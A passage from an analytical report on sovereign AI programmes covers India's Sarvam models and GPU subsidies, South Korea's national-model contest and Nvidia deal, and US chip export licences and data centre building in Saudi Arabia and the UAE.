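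### Sarvam and BharatGen: training from scratch

Sarvam, a founding member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, began with adaptation too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), its earlier Sarvam M was a version of Mistral Small. In February 2026 it launched two models that it had trained from scratch:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
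|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The larger run took about 40% more computation than Soofi S. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes a cluster of more than 4,096 H100 GPUs at Yotta, an Indian cloud company. At the usual speed of a Hopper chip, that many GPUs could do the main training of Sarvam 105B in about five days.

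Sarvam used Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM for pretraining and NeMo RL for post-training. Engineers from the two companies worked together to make the finished models run faster, according to Nvidia. At the launch, Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, told Business Today (*Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, 2026) that everything was done from scratch, "with no data dependency". That claim is too strong, because Nvidia's case study lists Nemotron datasets among what Sarvam used, though it does not specify the stage, and Sarvam's own account mentions open datasets as a source of prompts for post-training.

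Outside tests have been less favorable than Sarvam's own. In April 2026, Sarvam 105B scored 18 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 23 for China's GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of similar size. Sarvam 30B scored 12, against 22 for Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. Both Sarvam models often made up an answer when they lacked the information.

That index does not focus on Indian languages, which are Sarvam's speciality. Sarvam reports that the 105B model won 90% of comparisons in them, with Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested an October 2026 version against newer rivals:

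| Test | Sarvam 105B | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian examination questions | 84.4 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| Facts about India, in Indian languages | 51.2 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Graduate-level science, in Indian languages | 72.5 | 88.2 | 84.4 |
| Translation from English (Indic Translation Bench) | 81.5 | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Fluency in conversation | 80.1 | 49.5 | 80.3 |

Nvidia's interest in the outcome does not explain why Google's model also beat Sarvam's on four of the five tests. The fluency test may favour Sarvam, since it scores the same four qualities as the company's own benchmark. Sarvam's large lead in translation comes from a single benchmark. On the other two translation benchmarks, Gemma 4 was two to three points ahead when translating into Indian languages. Two foreign general-purpose models did better on facts about India than the one Indians trained from scratch,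 which counts against the cultural argument that Huang made in Dubai.

BharatGen is a government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its first model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and covered Hindi and English. Its successor, Param2, has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, and covers all 22 languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report that Param2 was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of Indian-language text, which BharatGen has not released. They did not include Param2 in their tests, so it is hard to compare with Sarvam's models.

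### How the state buys GPU time

The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of 104 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.2 billion at 88 rupees to the dollar. Over 40% of the budget is for computing power, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

Cloud companies bid to supply GPU time at an hourly price, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate. The winners buy and run the machines, and the state pays part of the bill for approved users. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an average rate of 115 rupees an hour after three rounds, and about 140 for an H100. Users pay about 65 rupees (74 cents) an hour, according to Sahdev. By August 2026 the providers had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs.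 At least three quarters of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were Nvidia's, but the scheme also accepts chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

Model builders receive most of the money. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026:

| Recipients | Share of the 12.75 billion rupees committed |
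|---|---|
| Builders of foundation models | 83% |
| Government departments and state companies | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 0.8% |

The builders' share comes from 16 approvals. The government planned to take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for its support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion in a $300 million funding round in June 2026.

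Official figures on computing time are hard to reconcile with ThePrint's count of subsidies. The news agency ANI, in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), reports 9.3 million approved GPU-hours. Even if the government paid the full 115 rupees per hour, these would cost about 1.1 billion rupees, a twelfth of the subsidies ThePrint counted. The official figure probably leaves out most of the time reserved for model builders.

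A senior official told Business Standard that there is not enough demand for GPUs in India, and the government is letting providers sell spare GPU time abroad at commercial rates. Yet Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that independent researchers and small companies struggle to get access. Both can be true if committees approve applications slowly or set requirements that small users can't meet.

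In the latest round, the state will buy five years of computing time on 10,000 more GPUs in advance and allocate it as applications arrive. Buying every hour at the average rate would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half of the Mission's total budget. The state would then bear the risk that the machines go unused.

### Private data centres

India's largest companies have announced far more capacity than they are known to be running. NVIDIA describes Yotta's cloud as "powered by" over 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs but doesn't say how many are in service. Techtouchasia's *India's AI mission powered by NVIDIA* (2026) reports the plans of the engineering group Larsen & Toubro and of E2E Networks.

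| Company | Announced | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | a one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar with Blackwell chips (October 2024) | no figure |
| Yotta | over 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | at least 4,096 H100s, which Sarvam used |
| Tata Communications | a large H100 cluster, then Blackwell chips (October 2024) | no figure |
| Larsen & Toubro | 30 megawatts in Chennai and 40 in Mumbai | a data centre in Chennai, size not given |
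| E2E Networks | a B200 cluster in Larsen & Toubro's Chennai site | no figure |

Reliance's subsidiary Jio, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E all supply GPU time to the IndiaAI Mission, so some of their chips are also counted in the Mission's 38,000 GPUs. By Kress's figure of about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, Larsen & Toubro's two sites could hold about 24,500, and Jamnagar could hold nine times the Mission's total.

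### Own models or other people's?

Vivek Raghavan, who founded Sarvam with Kumar, says in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) that the country is "exporting data and importing intelligence", as it exported cotton and imported cloth under colonial rule. That is a reason to run models in India, but those models could still be foreign.

A better reason for India to train its own models is that it could lose access to foreign ones, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as one protection, but warns that they are more exposed to politics than people assume. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020. An Indian company cannot count on getting the next version. If the supply stops, it will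 need people who know how to train a base model, and Sarvam now has them.

The best-known advocate of building applications is Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and architect of India's digital identity system, Aadhaar. He has argued that India should let Silicon Valley spend billions on large models, then use those models to build smaller ones for its own needs. Test results support his argument, since Gemma 4, which is free to download, already does better than Sarvam 105B on most tasks in Indian languages. Woodward and Rogoyski also consider training frontier models out of reach for all but a handful of states, with costs growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

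Sahdev objects to the Mission's priorities whichever side is right. He argues that computing power gets cheaper without India's help, so public money should go to collecting text and speech in Indian languages, which nobody else will pay for. A planning model by Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, gives a reason to balance data and computing power. It rates a country's data (D) and computing power (C) from 0 to 1, and its formula for the country's control over models includes a term proportional to D × C. The product is 0.16 when D is 0.2 and C is 0.8, but 0.25 when both are 0.5. The formula is an assumption, but it fits Nvidia's experience with Hindi, for which the company had plenty of chips but had to translate most of its text from English.

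On 17 November 2026, the day of Raghavan's speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs Sarvam's own models and foreign ones on GPUs in India. Some of the foreign models are Chinese, and critics asked why a company with state support was selling access to them. According to Amar Ujala, a Hindi newspaper, the government denied that Sarvam had misused the support, and Sarvam said the service ran on GPUs bought with private money. Sarvam also plans a trillion-parameter model for work such as coding and cybersecurity. If training it took as much computation as training Mistral's Large 4, the 4,096 GPUs at Yotta would need about three months.

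There is little evidence so far of how much Indians use the domestic models. Nvidia says in its case study that Sarvam "now reaches 1.4 billion Indians", but that is the country's population. The figure is based on a contract with the Aadhaar authority, which uses Sarvam's voice system to collect feedback and warn people of fraud. Tata Capital and Infosys use its agents for sales and customer support. ANI counts 62 prototypes and 20 deployed applications from the Mission as a whole. Raghavan says many Indians are proud that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT.

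## South Korea: a state contest over what counts as a domestic model

India subsidises GPU time and lets model builders decide how much foreign technology to use, whereas South Korea's government buys GPUs and lends some to the leading teams in a contest to build a national model. In January 2026 the government had to decide how much of a national model could be foreign, and it expelled Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, for reusing a Chinese component.

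### The 260,000 GPUs

Nvidia announced the agreement on 31 October 2025, at the APEC summit in Gyeongju. "It's vital that we build the ecosystem, not just the AI infrastructure," Huang said there, according to Martin, in *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*. NVIDIA (2025) and its partners divided the GPUs as follows:

| Buyer | GPUs | Main purpose | Known progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
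| Government | up to 50,000 | computing for researchers, start-ups and national models | about 10,000 installed |
| Samsung | over 50,000 | designing and making chips | no figure |
| SK Group | over 50,000 | chip research, and a cloud for its subsidiaries and outside customers | first phase due in late 2027 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | self-driving cars, factories and robots | no figure |
| Naver | over 60,000 | its own models and AI for industry | no figure |

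About four fifths of the GPUs are for companies, and most of those will help make chips and cars. The cultural argument for sovereign AI therefore has little to do with most of this deal.

The 260,000 GPUs are a five-year target (Yoo, *South Korea fast-tracks GPU imports, eyes major rollout of domestic chips*, 2025). Nvidia reaffirmed it the day after Huang resigned (The Korea Times, *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation*, 2026). The first state-funded chips had arrived in December 2025. In November 2026 the vice-minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, said that 10,000 chips, about 4% of the target, were in the country and in use (CNA, *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies*, 2026).

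"In use" may be an overstatement. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* cites industry sources who said 51.8% of the 10,104 GPUs were in use in September. The government had allocated all of them to 215 projects, so Ryu may have been counting GPUs that projects had reserved but were not running.

The state has kept buying GPUs, spending 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 in 2025 and 2.08 trillion on 9,704 in 2026, according to Choi's *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (2026). The cost per GPU rose from 115 million won to 214 million (about $160,000, including installation), but the newer chips are faster. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) equates the 2026 purchase to about 19,000 B200s, or 109 million won each, so the price of a given amount of computing power hardly changed. The two purchases cover 45% of the government's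 share.

### The contest and the borrowed vision encoder

The science ministry launched the contest in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted a domestic model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's best. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. Its call for entries asked for models that Koreans had designed and pretrained, and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. The call did not settle whether a team could train most of a model and borrow the rest.

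The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025. Within days, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. His evidence was that certain parameters in the two models had a cosine similarity close to 1, the value for two lists of numbers that point in exactly the same direction. But the parameters he compared only rescale the signals between layers. They usually start at 1 and stay positive, so their similarity is high even between unrelated models. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2) and (1.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.98, although one rises and the other falls. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised.

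The case against Naver was much stronger. Its entry processed images with a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers a language model can process. The encoder's parameters were almost identical to those of the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Most of these parameters start as random numbers, so two separate training runs would not arrive at the same values. Naver acknowledged the reuse, saying that it had deliberately chosen a proven external part and that the core language model was its own.

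On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver was among the top four on points, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. Under the rule that came out of the dispute, a team may use an open-source design but must reset the parameters and train them itself.

Under this rule, Germany's Soofi S would count as a domestic model, even though its design and over 80% of its first-phase training text came from Nvidia. India's Sarvam 105B would also count. Japan's Stockmark and Swallow models would not, because they started from parameters that Nvidia or Meta had trained. Japan's Digital Agency, however, accepted adapted foreign models when it chose candidate models for civil servants to use.

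The rule makes sense if the state is paying for skills, since a team that has trained every part of a model can also repair and improve each one. It is a poorer test of dependence, because Alibaba could not have taken back an encoder that Naver had already downloaded, and Naver could have trained a replacement later. Training text influences what a model knows and how it answers much more than the encoder does, but the rule on parameters does not cover it.

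### The best score was not enough

The ministry reopened the contest to fill a vacant place. Naver declined to compete for it, and the start-up Motif Technologies won it. In August 2026 the four teams submitted new models, and the ministry had Artificial Analysis test them. iNews24's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026) gives the scores on the firm's general index:

| Model | Team | Total parameters | Score | Result |
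|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | no figure | 47 | eliminated |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | advanced |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | over 700 billion | 31 | advanced |

LG's figure is an estimate based on the company's statement that it had more than tripled the size of its previous model, which had 236 billion parameters. Size evidently did not decide the ranking. LG had earned the most benchmark points in the first stage, and it described its slower progress in the second as a necessary step towards very large models.

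Motif's model led the other Korean models on the index by a wide margin, but the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. Other benchmarks counted for 15, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. If the ministry converted index scores to points proportionally, Motif's lead over LG was worth 4 points. According to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, the best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user evaluation, so a poor result there could cancel Motif's lead. Ryu said that Motif had fallen short on usability. Among its rivals, Upstage had built its model into the web portal Daum.

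Motif objected. *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"* (Seo, 2026) reports the ministry's answer that the companies had agreed to the weights in advance. That is a fair answer on procedure, but the contest's target was 95% of the world's best performance, and it removed the team that was closest. In November a ministry official, Eom Yeol, listed the best scores by country at a meeting hosted by iNews24: 63 for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for South Korea. Motif thus reached 75% of the American score. Upstage, the best of the remaining teams in August, reached 59%. The index was not designed for such percentages, but on any reasonable reading both teams were far short of 95%.

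The domestic models also need to become much more usable. Eom said about 91% of Koreans who used an AI app in October had used ChatGPT. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September that many workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models, according to iNews24.

The ministry will pick two finalists in February 2027. Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 B200s in the second half of 2026. In six months of continuous use at the average speed of the Soofi S run, 1,000 B200s could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, three quarters of the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. Ryu considers that too little to keep up with the frontier. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to start a separate programme for frontier models in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. That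 would buy about 22,000 GPUs at the 2026 price, and Ryu wants private investors to match it. Even then, he called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and said the target was China's best models instead (Ahn (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and ministries would probably prefer a domestic frontier model once one existed. Bae replies that many industrial tasks need a cheaper, faster or more specialised model. He is right, but a frontier team could also produce smaller models, as most leading developers do.

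### Nvidia's free package and the CUDA comparison

While the contest was running, Nvidia offered Korean developers much of what they would need to build a model. On 20 April 2026 it published seven million Korean personas, invented people it uses to vary training examples, under a licence that permits commercial use. It based them on official statistics and data from Naver Cloud, among other sources. The next day, at a developer event in Seoul, Nvidia vice-president Bryan Catanzaro explained how the company had trained its larger Nemotron models. He said better selection of training data had cut pretraining time to about a quarter on the same hardware. Developers at the event also built software agents with Nvidia's tools, according to Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA to Support Korean AI Ecosystem"...Sharing Nemotron Expertise*.

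Digital Today, a Korean technology publication, compares this package with CUDA, which Nvidia also gave away. As researchers wrote more code for CUDA, it became harder for them to leave Nvidia. Digital Today argues that the free models, data and training tools will have the same effect because they work best on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia designs the models and hardware together. Its recent racks connect 72 GPUs so closely that each can use the others' memory, which suits mixture-of-experts models, and Nemotron 3's architecture makes use of this. On a system with slower connections, the chips would be idle more of the time.

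The argument applies to some parts of the package much better than to others:

| Part | Does it work without Nvidia's chips? | What switching takes |
|---|---|---|
| Korean personas | yes, they are text | nothing |
| Nemotron models | yes, if the other chip's software supports every type of layer | conversion and testing, and perhaps more memory |
| NeMo and Megatron training software | partly; the code is open, and AMD maintains a version of Megatron for its own GPUs | rewriting code and tuning it again |
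| Racks and the links between GPUs | no | new machines |

Memory matters because Nvidia's newer chips can directly process parameters stored in a four-bit format. In that format, the 550 billion parameters of Nemotron 3 Ultra take up about 275 gigabytes. They would take up twice as much on a chip that requires eight bits per parameter.

The cost of switching depends mainly on how well the other chips perform. Suppose ten engineers at $200,000 a year spend six months moving a team's training software to another maker's chips. That costs $1 million. Renting 1,000 GPUs for six months at $4 an hour costs about $17.5 million. If the new chips rent for the same price but run the software at 70% of the speed, the same work takes 43% more time and costs an extra $7.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that lost speed can easily cost more than rewriting the code. To win the customer,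 a rival would have to offer its chips for at least 30% less or help tune the software.

Running a finished model without Nvidia's chips is easier than training one without them, and South Korea is trying it. The government plans to run civil servants' AI services on Korean-made NPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and compare the chips' speed and cost with those of GPUs, according to *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로* (Han, 2026). Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. If these efforts succeed, South Korea will need fewer Nvidia chips to run its models, though the teams would still train them on Nvidia's B200s. South Korea also has more bargaining power than most of Nvidia's customers, because SK hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory that Nvidia's GPUs require.

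The comparison with CUDA is therefore weak for the personas and models but fairly strong for the training software. As in Germany, the machines create the greatest dependence.

### Nvidia's reply and Naver's choice

Catanzaro was open about Nvidia's interest. "Whenever good things happen in AI, it is an opportunity for Nvidia to grow," he said in a lecture at Seoul National University, according to Digital Today. He argued that developers have more options when they start from open technology they can change. That is true of a company that would otherwise rent a closed model, but less relevant to one that can already train its own. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, raises the more useful question for such a company, which is how much choice of hardware it will have left after adopting Nvidia's software.

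Naver is such a company, and in June 2026 it joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of developers that helps Nvidia build open models. NAVER Cloud says frontier models now require more data, testing and specialist knowledge than a single company can easily assemble. It expects to use what it learns to improve its own model, HyperCLOVA X, in Korean, coding and mathematics, and says its engineers also propose changes to Nemotron's architecture. It stresses that it trains HyperCLOVA X from scratch on its own data, the standard it failed to meet in January.

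The ministry had no objection to Naver as a supplier. Two days before Naver published its reasons, the ministry chose it to install and operate 4,120 of the 9,704 GPUs in the 2026 purchase, the largest share of the three companies selected.

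## Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates: chips under US licence

Since 2023, Nvidia has needed US export licences to ship GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though it can ship them to South Korea without one. US officials therefore help decide how many chips the two Gulf countries get and who may use them. Both countries are planning for far more computing power than a national language model needs, and most of the capacity with a known tenant is for American companies.

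### Country caps and the deals that replaced them

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. It exempted 18 close allies, including South Korea, Japan, Germany and France, and kept tighter controls on China. Most other countries, including the Gulf states and India, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs between 2025 and 2027. The rule allowed more for companies that met American security standards. A local company could get up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027, and an American cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one of these countries.

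The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The administration promised a replacement, but in July 2026 a senior official told Congress that it no longer planned one, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A separate export rule followed in November 2026.

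The new deals came during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the same week his administration dropped the caps. Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a five-gigawatt campus that would start with one gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States and says G42, the Emirates' national champion, leads the consortium. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

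The full campus would hold about 1.75 million GPUs, based on Kress's figure of about 350,000 per gigawatt. A GB300 counts for at least two H100s, so the old rule's allowance for a local company would have covered less than a tenth of the campus's GPUs.

### How a licence works

The seller normally applies for an export licence. The applicant can be Nvidia, a server maker, or an American cloud company that wants to equip its own data centre abroad. The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and names the chips, the buyer and the intended users. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can object. BIS estimates that an application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, but a decision could take months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Russian technology site ServerNews summarises.

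In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the two national champions, G42 and Humain, their first large approvals. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not list. Morgan Lewis describes the requirements on Emirati companies only by type: physical security, cybersecurity and measures against diversion, the transfer of chips to people not allowed to have them.

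At Kress's ratio, 35,000 chips need about 100 megawatts. The approval therefore covered about half of the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts, unless American partners brought in more chips under their own licences.

In July 2026 the United States replaced individual licences in the Emirates with a list of approved recipients. These are the terms for advanced chips in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

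| Recipient in the Emirates | Licence needed? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no | excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | no | ends on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | no | no end date |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
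| Any other company | yes | may apply to join the list |

A company applies to join by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy departments no role. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official says the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration over companies like G42.

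G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption beyond April 2027 if they "become U.S. companies" by then. Otherwise they must apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean anything from moving the legal headquarters to selling a majority of the shares to Americans. On the stricter readings, the Emirates would have to give up domestic ownership of the company that runs the chips to keep easy access to them.

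Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences. Its first 18,000 chips and the 27,000 it announced in October 2026 total 45,000, more than the November 2025 approval covers, and many of the new chips are from the more powerful Vera Rubin generation. Humain has not said whether the second order overlaps with earlier plans, and an American tenant might bring its own licence. If neither covers the excess, Humain will need further US approval before completing the order.

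### What the Gulf gave in return

The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said in May 2025 that the American sites the Emirates finance must be at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, so the five-gigawatt campus would commit the country to paying for at least another five gigawatts in America. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) also lists Emirati investments in American energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals. The Emirates have promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, though not all of it is for AI.

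G42 had begun moving away from China before this. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. ServerNews reports that G42 is believed to have agreed with the US government around that time to stop working with China.

Military help also contributed to the exemption. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the July rule as recognition of Emirati support in the war that began in February 2026, and the rule mentions the country's "key role" in the American operation. An exemption based on a military alliance could end if the alliance weakens. BIS can also change the rule without advance notice or public comment, because its export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for both. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about access to frontier models,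 advise dependent countries to negotiate guarantees of access. The Emirates have obtained very favourable terms for chips, but the rule does not guarantee that those terms will last.

### What had been built by late 2026

G42 is building the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI (G42, 2025). Construction began in 2025. In January 2026, G42 was still waiting for its first chips under the November approval. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the start date for the first 200 megawatts. In December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that two buildings for this first stage were complete. They could hold about 70,000 GPUs, four times as many as Mistral's site south of Paris, but some of the chips may not have arrived.

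The war has changed the plans for the other four gigawatts. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Reuters' sources say the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground, with air defences against drones and missiles. G42 says work is going as planned. Separate sites would suit a service that answers users' questions, but training one model on GPUs that are far apart is harder.

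Saudi Arabia has made less progress. By September 2026, Humain and its partner DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, was still out to tender in October (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

Humain aims to reach three gigawatts by 2030. In November it signed $667 million of loans from a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The oil company Saudi Aramco has also taken a 49% stake, in a deal providing about $2.6 billion for future investment. At Huang's $60 billion per gigawatt, three gigawatts would cost $180 billion, so these two sources cover less than 2%. Humain has a strong reason to look for foreign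 tenants, because tenants that bring their own chips would considerably reduce its share of the cost.

### Who the computers are for

| Project | Known tenant or user | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 1,000 megawatts |
| Humain's data centre for xAI | xAI | about 500 megawatts |
| Humain's October 2026 expansion | an unnamed American company | 50 megawatts |
| The same | Humain Cloud | 20 megawatts |
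| The same | not stated | 14 megawatts |
| Humain's first supercomputer | Humain | 18,000 GPUs |
| Aleria in Abu Dhabi | described as sovereign AI | 16,000 Nvidia chips |

Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* names xAI as the first customer of the 500-megawatt site. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports the share set aside for the unnamed American company. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) gives the figures for Aleria.

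At Kress's ratio, Aleria's GPUs and those in Humain's first supercomputer need just under 100 megawatts together. Including Humain Cloud, domestic users have about 115 megawatts and American companies have 1,550, or 93% of the capacity with a known user. The split is rough, because most of these projects are unfinished, Humain Cloud may rent to foreigners, and OpenAI will serve Emirati customers from Abu Dhabi. But it is consistent with the preliminary agreement for the Emirates that Reuters reported in May 2025, under which G42 would get a fifth of up to 500,000 chips a year and American companies the rest.

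Humain's Red Sea campus follows the same commercial logic. Its first customer is Nebius, the Dutch neocloud, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the Emirates. Both countries are using their cheap energy, land and capital to rent computing capacity to foreign AI companies. That may be a good investment, but it has little to do with what Huang, in Dubai, called owning the production of one's own intelligence.

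Humain also buys from Nvidia's rivals. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported one expansion in August, and AMD's chips could use up to a gigawatt by 2030. Buying from rivals gives Humain more bargaining power over prices but doesn't reduce its dependence on Washington, because AMD is also American and its advanced chips need the same licences.

### The national models

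The best-known Gulf models come from state institutions. ALLaM, which the Saudi data authority developed and Humain now runs, specialises in Arabic. The version behind the Humain Chat app, launched in August 2025, has 34 billion parameters. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. The largest, Falcon 180B, came out in 2023 after training on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

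Training Falcon 180B took more than seven times the compute used for Soofi S. The institute trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 GPUs rented from Amazon. Falcon 180B scored about 70% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and well below GPT-4's 86%. At the average speed per chip of the Soofi run, Humain's first 18,000 chips could repeat Falcon 180B's training in a little over four days.

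K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, shows how hard it is to keep the Chinese and American supply chains apart. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released it with G42 in September 2025, four months after the chip agreement. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, and ran the finished model on chips from the American company Cerebras. They reported a score of about 91% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that the training data included about half the problems from another mathematics test used to evaluate the model, so at least that score was unreliable. The university based the next version on a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch.

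### The dispute over the deals

Supporters say the deals tie the Gulf to American technology. The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and values the approvals as a precedent. If Gulf companies use American chips, their engineers will write software for those chips, and the US government can see where the chips go and refuse to send more. It would have none of this influence over a data centre using Huawei's chips, which ServerNews notes Huawei tried to sell in the Emirates. The Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China is the best evidence for this argument. How much the United States had to offer in return depends on how many chips Huawei could have supplied, and supporters rarely give a figure.

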